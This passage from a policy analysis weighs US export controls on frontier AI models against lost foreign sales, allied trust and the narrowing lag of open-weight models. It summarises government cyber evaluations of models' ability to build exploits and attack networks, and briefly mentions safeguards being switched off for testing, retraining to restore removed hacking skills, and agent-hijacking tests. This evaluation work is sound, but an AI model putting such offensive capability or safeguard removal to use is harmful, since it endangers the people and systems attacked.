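Allies would lose defensive tools when they most need them. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Withholding the strongest models from British defenders would leave them facing attackers who might have obtained similar ones by theft or through proxies. Vetted programmes such as Project Glasswing let chosen foreign defenders keep access, which could largely address this problem for power companies and banks, but most smaller organisations would still go without.

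A strict ban would also shut out the AI Security Institute, a foreign government body. Unless the ban exempted foreign testers, the United States would lose one of its best sources of evidence about whether its own models had become dangerous.

Revenue from foreign customers helps pay for the computing power behind America's lead. Anthropic counts revenue as an American strength and the lack of it as a Chinese weakness. If AI advances fast, though, American companies may be able to bear the loss of that revenue for a while. Computing power is scarce, as Anthropic's planned limits on Fable 5 showed, and chips that no longer serve foreigners could serve Americans or run experiments. If a ban reduced American companies' computing power by a fifth, an advantage of 11 to 1 over China would still be about 9 to 1. It is less clear whether investors would keep financing new data centres for companies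 that could sell only at home. They might if they expected superintelligence within two years, but few can be sure of that.

The chip lead also depends on allies, since Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies make much of the equipment and many of the chips. Controls on China work only if those countries' governments cooperate, and they may be less willing to if Washington denies them models trained on the chips. Weaker cooperation seems more serious than lost sales, because computing power is the hardest part of the American advantage for rivals to copy.

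Withholding a model can also deprive a company of its foreign-born researchers' work, but the government can mostly avoid this by exempting the company's own staff, as Lutnick did in June. The exemption matters most just before AI can replace researchers, when a laboratory still depends on human judgement for the decisions that are hardest to check. Once a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones, locking out some of its people would slow it much less. But an exemption also increases the number of people who could leak the recipe, and the government would have to vet them.

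The strongest objection to export controls is that the lead may come from companies using models internally, not from restricting who can buy them. The speed-up that METR estimated happened inside Anthropic. A company can use a new model for its own research before selling it, and it can keep a superhuman AI researcher entirely to itself. Until release, it has the whole advantage without an export ban. A ban adds something only after release, by stopping foreign laboratories from using or distilling the model while the company works on its successor. That still helps, since the successor arrives sooner if the leader alone has the best tools. But as releases speed up, the period a ban can protect gets shorter, and more of the lead depends on how companies use their unreleased models.

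The value of a lead also depends on what the leader does with it. Anthropic shares Aschenbrenner's view that a close race is bad for safety, and adds that safety talks with China go best when America is well ahead. Lifland and colleagues worry more about the leader. They think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and they want the whole industry to slow down, ideally followed by an international agreement. If they are right, a six-month lead is valuable mainly as time to be careful, and a company that uses it to build the next model faster would reach the dangerous point sooner.

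## What withholding costs if AI advances slowly

If AI advances slowly, a short lead is worth little, but withholding models still does harm. When a government withholds a model, foreign customers stop paying for it, and those who built on it have to rebuild. Keeping the option to withhold also does harm, mainly by reducing trust, even while every model stays on sale. The June 2026 order gives some evidence about both kinds of harm, though most of it is about sales.

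### How much foreigners buy

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a brief Chinese report on the company's IPO prospectus. Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) gives total revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025 and $11.555 billion for the second quarter of 2026 alone. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.956 billion. If the foreign share is still a third, foreign customers paid about $5.7 billion in that quarter, or nearly $23 billion a year at the same rate.

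Sacra reports that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026. The United States has about 340 million people, so even if every American uses ChatGPT, at least roughly two-thirds of its users live elsewhere. The foreign share of OpenAI's revenue could be much lower, since most users pay nothing.

A ban on all foreign sales would put all of this money at risk. A ban on only the strongest models would cost less, but it would reduce revenue even if every customer stayed. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, against $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5. A foreign customer who had to switch from Fable to Opus and used the same number of tokens would pay 60% less.

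### What the 18 days cost

The June shutdown probably cost Anthropic little in direct sales, since Fable 5 had been out for only three days and subscribers paid nothing extra for it. Foreign customers provided a third of revenue, or about $42 million a day in the second quarter. If they had all bought nothing for 18 days, Anthropic would have lost about $760 million, under 7% of the quarter's revenue. The actual loss must have been far smaller, even including lost sales to Americans.

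Evidence about what customers lost is anecdotal. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit before it had to prove any damage.

It is also hard to tell whether customers left after the June order. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), attributes this to customers' dislike of several Claude models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra, Fable's data retention rules and perhaps the season. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. These factors could explain the slowdown without the June order.

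But a moderate loss could easily go unnoticed in these figures. If a tenth of foreign spending had disappeared because of the order, growth in the third quarter would have been 47% instead of 52%, and no outsider could detect that difference. Existing customers were also increasing their spending about ninefold in a year, which would offset many departures.

A loss for Anthropic is also not necessarily a loss for the United States. Sacra describes companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them when a new release changes which is better. A French firm that switched from Anthropic to OpenAI in June hurt Anthropic but didn't change the American share of the market. Measuring the national cost would require knowing how much spending left American suppliers altogether.

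The closest thing to such a measure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. This big shift is almost no evidence of the order's effect, because the figure was published on 1 July, the day Fable 5 came back, and the rise had been under way for well over a year. OpenRouter also cautions that the volume of tokens it handles does not translate directly into users or spending.

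### Why customers matter more when progress is slow

A company that loses foreign customers can use the freed chips for research, but if AI advances slowly, that research is worth less while the chips cost the same. Dina (2026) reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that Anthropic's early draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion of spending on computing over a decade, about 80% of which the company could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. By November the total had reached about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Foreign sales at the third quarter's rate would cover about a third of the amount due in those twelve months.

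Anthropic would not collapse if a third of the market were closed. It had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But it needs investors to keep believing that its revenue will grow enough to meet its commitments, and they would have good reason to doubt that if AI were also advancing slowly.

Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute gives the broader argument for market share in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (2026). He thinks AI depends on scale more than most industries do. Each additional user gives the developer more data and feedback, and other companies write software and build expertise around the leading models. Countries that build on American AI are more likely to adopt American technical standards, buy other American products and work with American researchers.

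Of these three effects, expertise seems the most convincing. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and its competitor PwC is building Claude into the services it sells. Consultants who know one supplier's products tend to recommend them. The data effect is probably weaker than Jamison suggests for business customers, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not train on their data by default. Standards do not always tie customers to whoever wrote them. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software and data, but competitors' models can use it too.

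The financial evidence suggests that customers can leave easily. Dina notes that many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contracts. At the end of September, the company's remaining contracted revenue was $13.8 billion, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Almost half of its 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, whose cloud platforms also sell competing models.

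This weakens the claim that early customers stay for good, but a ban could still be expensive. Customers who can leave easily can also return easily if they haven't spent much on the alternative. A bank that loses access to a model for 18 days will send its requests to another one until the ban ends. If it expects to lose access for a year, it may buy servers, retrain its staff and rewrite its software around a model it can run itself. It would then have little reason to switch back when the ban ended. The cost of a ban therefore probably grows faster than its length.

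### What foreign buyers heard

The reactions abroad bear mostly on the holding cost, because they were about what Washington might do next. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, said the case "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty", as Marta Granados Hernández reported for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, told colleagues that Europe cannot keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. She wanted to reserve European data and markets for European technology at first. A law that did this would cost the United States more than losing some nervous customers, because it would shut out every American supplier, however reliable.

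Neither statement came with money. The EU had also announced its plan to rely less on American cloud services, chips and models shortly before the order, so the plan cannot be a response to it. The same is true of much of what allied governments have put into AI of their own:

| Place | Commitment before June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | €13.5 million in 2023 for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model |
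| Canada | C$2 billion in the 2024 budget, mainly for computing capacity |
| EU | A plan in February 2025 to raise €20 billion for very large AI data centres |
| France | €109 billion of investment pledges in February 2025, mostly private and much of it from abroad |
| Britain | Up to £500 million in 2025 for a unit to support domestic AI |

These governments had already decided that they did not want to depend entirely on American companies. New funding after June that a government justified by citing American unreliability would be much stronger evidence than speeches that the order raised the holding cost.

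Competitors reacted faster. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the order and promised access without borders, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published one a day later. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser see all three as responses to the order. That can be true only of the marketing, because a competitive model can't be trained that quickly. Still, Sakana's advertisement suggests the company thought buyers had started to worry about export controls.

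The worry remained after the order was lifted. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argued that once an export control has been used this way, any later administration can use it against any laboratory. It called the order an effective advertisement for other countries' own AI. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) predicted that some countries would decline American AI and probably turn to Chinese products. It also noted that poorer countries were already choosing open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, so US export controls will not be the cause of every future loss there.

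Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again and that this could bring "significant reputational harm" with customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list almost any conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how large the harm is. Still, a foreign buyer can read, in Anthropic's own words, that the company cannot promise to keep its models running.

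### The blurred satellite signal

The United States has held an option like this over its allies before. The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites broadcast an encrypted signal for armed forces and an open one for everyone else. Early tests showed that the open signal was much more accurate than planned, so from 1990 the Pentagon deliberately added errors to it, a practice called Selective Availability. These errors could make civilian receivers wrong by up to 100 metres. In effect, civilians everywhere, including Americans, got a less capable tier of the service.

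The blurring of the civilian GPS signal became harder to justify during the 1990s. In the Gulf War the Pentagon switched it off because it had too few military receivers and its troops were carrying civilian ones. Engineers also learned to cancel the errors by comparing the signal with a ground station at a known position. The US Coast Guard built a network of these stations to broadcast corrections to ships, so the government was paying to correct errors it had introduced itself. President Clinton ended the blurring, known as Selective Availability, on 1 May 2000, and typical civilian errors fell to about 20 metres or less overnight. He pointed out at the time that the United States could still withhold the signal from a particular region if its security required that.

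The European Commission had proposed Galileo, a separate system under civilian control, in 1999. EU governments could have dropped it once the blurring stopped, but nearly two years later, in March 2002, they approved money to develop it. A few months before that, Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, had written to NATO governments to argue against it. In 2007, talks with the private companies that were supposed to share the cost collapsed, and taxpayers took over. The same year, the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to blur the signal. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, and the EU had spent around €10 billion on it by 2020.

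The United States never cut its European allies off from GPS, so this looks like a nearly pure case of holding cost. But European governments also wanted aerospace jobs and a share of the satellite services market, and some might have paid for Galileo even if GPS had been a civilian system from the start. Clinton's decision also ended only the blurring of the signal, so it doesn't show whether a binding promise never to deny the signal would have changed European minds.

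Galileo ended the United States' sole control of satellite navigation but took few users from GPS, because both signals are free and most new phones use them together. In 2004 American negotiators had to agree with the EU on how Galileo would share the radio spectrum, so that US forces could jam it in a war without jamming their own signal. If an American president switched off GPS over a region today, most receivers there would keep working on other countries' satellites. The commercial loss would be larger for AI, because customers pay for each request and usually send it to only one supplier's model.

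Galileo took nearly eighteen years from proposal to first services. If AI advances fast, an alternative that took that long would hardly matter. If AI advances slowly, allies have time to build one, so the holding cost is probably higher in a slow world. The worked example used a holding cost of 2 for both worlds. If it stays at 2 in a fast world, the option stops being worth having once the slow-world figure passes 5.5, a little under half the loss from a lasting ban.

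Frontier AI is much harder to duplicate than a navigation system. Anthropic owes several times Galileo's total cost for the next year of computing alone. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. They conclude that most states can control where a model runs and what happens to their data, but cannot keep pace with the leaders in training models. An ally that wanted its own alternative, as Europe did with Galileo, would probably have to accept one weaker than the American models.

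### Selling with one hand

Keeping the option to withhold models also works against a US government programme. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, which helps companies sell complete AI systems abroad as packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The government offers the chosen companies faster export licences, priority for federal credit, diplomatic support and a coordinated contact across agencies, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*. Applications closed on 30 June 2026, the day the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models.

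A package makes the problem worse because its parts depend on one another. A letter to the model's developer could leave the country that bought the package with a data centre whose main software no longer works. If a federal lender had financed the purchase, the government would also have put its own loan at risk. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, told Axios that the order showed the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant" to decision makers.

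Industry sources told Axios that foreign customers would now find it harder to commit to American AI. But Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, thought the order could be a one-off and that the programme was still worth joining, though companies would have to plan for part of a package suddenly becoming unavailable. The obvious way to do that is to design each system so that the buyer can swap in another model. That protects the sale of the chips and cloud service but also makes it easier for the customer to drop the American model later. A White House spokesperson defended the order as balancing innovation and national security.

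### How far the case for wide sale goes

Graylin and Rosenwasser want the United States to keep its models open to the world and regulate them at home. They think the gains from AI will spread whatever Washington does, and that no country can keep them for itself. They see chip controls as a warning, because the gap with China narrowed over three years of tightening. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the gap might have narrowed further without the controls, and nobody can observe that case.

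James Lewis, also of CEPA, argues that the June order damaged America's reputation without any benefit, since several other countries have hacking abilities close to America's. He expects European and Asian customers to look for "less erratic" suppliers, and more false alarms in Washington. Lewis thinks most risks from AI are incremental and many of the warnings exaggerated. His conclusion follows easily if AI advances slowly, but it would not persuade someone who sees a one-in-three chance that AI advances quickly. He gives no figures for the customers he expects to leave.

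Lewis himself doubts that those customers will turn to Europe, which leaves China as the only alternative supplier. Many allied governments would hesitate to run public services on Chinese models, and for the hardest tasks the closest substitutes for an American model are other American models. How much downloadable Chinese models widen these customers' options depends on how good the models are.

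Defenders of the order can also point out that it was short and that most models stayed on sale. This answers the concern about lost sales well, but it only partly answers the concern about the holding cost, since buyers now know that the government will act within hours. However, the government left Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 alone even during an alarm, so a cautious foreign buyer might conclude that only the newest models are at risk of being withheld and build on the previous generation. If AI is advancing slowly, the buyer loses little by being a generation behind. The American company still makes the sale, at the lower price, and the buyer has to trust that the next order will also spare older models.

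Jamison accepts restrictions where a model has clear military uses or the buyer is an adversary's government, but he objects to cutting off everyone else as well. Wider restrictions cost far more. American AI companies already restrict access from China, so a ban aimed only at China would lose them very little lawful revenue. The June order covered every foreigner, and nearly all the sales it put at risk were to customers in countries the United States was trying to win over.

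## How open-weight models limit the option

Withholding a model denies a foreign buyer only that model's advantage over the best substitute the buyer can still get. A ban therefore takes a lot away when the model is far ahead of everything else, but much less when the buyer can switch to a close rival.

Substitutes limit the option most when Washington cannot also withhold them. When it stopped Anthropic from selling Fable 5 abroad in June 2026, it could also have stopped OpenAI from selling GPT-5.5 abroad. It could not have withheld V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because people around the world already had copies. Whatever Washington does, foreigners can still use the best open-weight models, which keep improving.

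### The foreign-availability test

Export law calls this problem "foreign availability." Under the Export Administration Regulations, it exists when buyers can get a comparable item from outside the United States in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. An exporter can ask the Commerce Department to rule on whether it exists. In 2015 the department lifted its control on a type of chip-etching machine after finding that a Chinese company was making a comparable one. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also states that controls by one country work less well on items widely available elsewhere. Its section on emerging technologies, which Lutnick cited in June, directs Commerce to consider how far other countries have developed the technology.

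The test is hard to apply to AI models. A Chinese model can match an American one in mathematics and trail it badly in hacking, whereas two etching machines can be comparable on every specification that matters. The source also has to be foreign, so GPT-5.5, the comparison Anthropic favoured in June, would not have counted. The procedure covers items controlled for national security reasons, so it might not apply to a letter about military-intelligence users.

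Even where the formal test does not apply, the question behind it is the right one to ask. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) discusses Anthropic's complaint about GPT-5.5, which Washington could have resolved by restricting that model too. Two weeks into the ban, Uren (2026) raised the more serious objection in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models were closing the gap, so nobody could limit powerful hacking abilities to trusted users. Whether that is true depends on the size of the gap.

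### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the older closed model that a new open-weight model matches and counting the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of the group's findings, puts the average lag behind the frontier in overall ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months since January 2026. The four-month gap is about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag of about eight months when it tested V4 Pro in April. It next tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar to an American model from December 2025 overall,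 and to one from February 2026 in hacking.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This estimate covers only hacking ability.

| Tester | Date | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall ability | 3 |
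| CAISI | April 2026 | Overall ability of V4 Pro | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

These figures don't show a clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag grew slightly, while AISI's estimate of the hacking lag shrank. The measured lag depends as much on the choice of tests as on the date. CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind overall, while AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks and more than seven months behind on long ones.

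All of these estimates also measure how long open-weight developers took to match older models, which may not predict how long they will take to match the newest ones. AISI cautions that its result does not show whether open-weight models will soon repeat the large jumps it saw in April 2026 from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Why the lag depends on the task

In CAISI's tests, the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview varied widely from test to test. GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93% on a set of hard science questions, and both scored at least 95% on three sets of competition mathematics problems. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80% on rewriting software in another programming language, and they scored 21% and 57% on building attacks on a browser. A test can't show a lag when every good model scores near the maximum, so an average that includes many such tests makes the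 gap look small.

Developers can also train models on published tests, either deliberately or because the questions end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. GLM-5.2 fits that pattern. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private.

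The gap is also wider on long tasks, at least in AISI's tests. GLM-5.2 trailed by about four months on short exercises and by nearly seven months on simulated attacks that required many steps in a row. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

An export ban would hurt some buyers more than others. A foreign laboratory or intelligence service wants the strongest model for long and difficult work, where open-weight models are furthest behind. An insurer that wants to summarise claims could switch to an open-weight model with little loss. Open-weight models therefore add to the commercial cost of a ban, because ordinary customers can leave more easily, but the ban would keep part of its security benefit.

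### The joint test of Kimi K3

The most careful comparison of an open-weight model with the frontier is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 for use over the internet on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together after the online release.

One part of the evaluation used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It scores points for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to running its own code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, and an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according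 to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the strongest American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other part was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the full attack once, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times.

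The two institutes called the assessment preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests, and their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The sample was also small, with one success in ten attempts, so the true rate could easily be a few per cent or a third. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

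The length of the lag depends on which result is used. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April, and an open-weight model completed it about three months later, in July. A government that wanted to keep foreigners from carrying out such an attack even once therefore had a lead of about three months. If it was concerned with attacks that usually succeed, it still had an advantage in July.

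The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the test. Kimi K3 ran with its own safeguards, which didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Fable 5's filters would have blocked most offensive work by a foreign hacker who bought it, so Kimi K3 may have been more useful to an attacker despite being the weaker model. Withholding the public version of Fable 5 might therefore not have denied that hacker anything, unless they had a way round the filters. The case for withholding Mythos 5, which had fewer filters, is much stronger.

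A lagging model can also be good enough for real attacks. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks that needed one click from the victim. The developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. GLM-5.3 did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. By Epoch AI's own measure, it was then six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking.

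Some analysts saw much less of a lag in the same model. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a lag of six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. On Artificial Analysis' tests, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were a few weeks old. Both results can be right, because Artificial Analysis measures overall ability and the joint test measured hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness in hacking. That seems plausible, because American companies filter most answers about attacks, so a rival has little to learn from.

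### Releases since the summer

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the strongest open-weight model. It scored 46 to 47 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On the Progress Index, a different measure, it reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days.

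*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot also reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. The gap in hacking ability may therefore stay wide partly because a Chinese company wants it to. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, and a well-funded group might manage to restore the lost skill, though that is probably harder than removing a refusal.

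Companies in France and the United States now release open-weight models too. In late October, the Paris company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. EconoTimes reports that Ergo reached Fable 5's level on the Progress Index 177 days after Fable 5. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*.

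### What the lag does to the option's value

The worked example assumed that a government which waits can still get 60% of the gain from withholding (s = 0.6). A simple formula ties that share to the lag:

s = (L − d)/T, kept between 0 and 1

L is the lag in months, d is the number of months before the government acts, and T is the number of months a lead must last to bring the full gain. If the government takes two months to act and the lead must last ten, an eight-month lag leaves six useful months out of ten, which gives the 0.6 in the original example. The table keeps the example's other numbers.

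| Lag in months | s | Value of keeping the option |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 4.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 4.4 |

The option is worth having only if open-weight models lag the frontier by more than four and a half months, a threshold in the middle of the published estimates. At four months, Epoch AI's figure for overall ability, the option has negative value. At the six to seven months Epoch AI measured for hacking, it is worth between 1.2 and 2. With a shorter lag, the option also needs a higher chance of a fast world to break even, 25% at four months compared with about 8% at eight.

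With a four-month lag, even an immediate export ban could secure only four of the ten months, and its score would fall from −1.6 to −6.4. Selling without reservation would then be the best of the three courses.

The formula probably undervalues the option in one respect, because it assumes that the lead rests on a single model. Once a government has recognised a fast world, it could withhold each new model from the day it is released, keeping foreigners a full lag behind for as long as the ban lasted. A ban might also lengthen the lag by making distillation harder. Lengthening it from four months to five would raise the option's value from −0.4 to 0.4.

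Only the lag in a fast world matters for s, and today's lag may also not be a good guide to it. If AI speeds up AI research, the leaders may pull further ahead. But the followers could use open-weight models to speed up their own research, and these would be only a few months behind the leaders' models.

### Who can run the models

A buyer with the weights still needs chips to run the model, and few companies would set up enough of their own for one as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, a common way to store them, the weights alone would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips, and answering queries would take more.

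Customers don't have to run their own copies of open-weight models, because cloud companies can run one copy for many customers at low prices. AISI calculated that a full attempt at The Last Ones, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

Low prices for open-weight models do not guarantee enough capacity to run them. In June, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. A sudden ban on American models would send many customers to open-weight models, and cloud companies might not have enough chips to serve them. Such a shortage would cause the ban to have its greatest effect in its first months and make it more expensive for the customers, most of them in friendly countries.

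A chip shortage probably hinders training the next open-weight model more than running the last one. In late November EconoTimes reported that American limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027 and stretch the wait between Moonshot's releases from six months to twelve or longer. If such delays raised the lag from six months to ten, the option's value in the example would rise from 1.2 to 4.4. If the government instead acted without any delay but the lag stayed at six months, the value would rise only to 2.8. Chip controls may therefore add more to the option's value than better warning systems would, although they also have drawbacks that the example leaves out.

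### Whether buyers will accept Chinese models

American companies' behaviour suggests that distrust of Chinese models does little to stop companies from using them. In a report of 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees found that both startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years. The chairs have a reason to stress the threat, and a list of companies doesn't show how much of each company's work runs on Chinese models. Still, if firms in the United States use these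 models against the wishes of senior members of Congress, firms in Brazil or Indonesia are unlikely to be more reluctant.

Running a downloaded model on one's own servers or an American cloud also removes the most common worry, that data will travel to China, but the model may still have hidden flaws. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 were fairly reassuring about one security risk, the hijacking of a model working as an agent with access to emails and files. None of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried succeeded, though the model resisted newly devised attacks less well than American closed models did.

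Distrust of Chinese models probably matters most to governments, armed forces and operators of power grids. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models to dependent states as a hedge, but think this hedge is more exposed to political pressure than people commonly assume. Washington could press its allies not to use Chinese models, as it did with Huawei's telecommunications equipment. Allies that agreed could still use Mistral's model, Amazon's and any others that companies outside China release. Their lag behind the frontier would be that of the best model they are willing to use, which may be longer than the lag of Chinese models.

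### Beijing's own option

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government has a large influence on how useful Washington's option is. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, and that the ideas included sorting models into tiers. The Straits Times, which carried the story as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), said the talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and that American models like Mythos had added to the authorities' concern. The Financial Times reported that officials were considering limits on downloads that would still let Chinese companies serve foreign users over the internet.

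That second idea would give Beijing the same option to withhold models that Washington has, and foreign buyers would lose the only kind of supply that nobody can withdraw.

Chinese leaders have since sent mixed signals. At an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for security and controllability (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Some observers concluded that Beijing had settled the matter, but Webster pointed out that the government had not yet decided how to balance these goals.

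On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of the country's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. It adds 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. It would cover deploying a restricted model abroad but not foreign use through programming interfaces, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. The outright bans, which are narrower than headlines suggested, would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a state media report. The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious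 code and restrict technology for finding software flaws. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was already downloadable when the draft came out, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted.

The ministries proposed automatic licences for open-source releases, so the draft would not end such releases. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account affiliated with state television, reports that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable. The registration requirement took effect on 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by 22 October. Comments on the list itself closed on 15 November, but it still appears to be a draft.

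Registration may be the most important part, because companies now have to go to officials before publishing, and officials can later refuse licences they now issue automatically. In practice little has changed so far, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro during the consultation.

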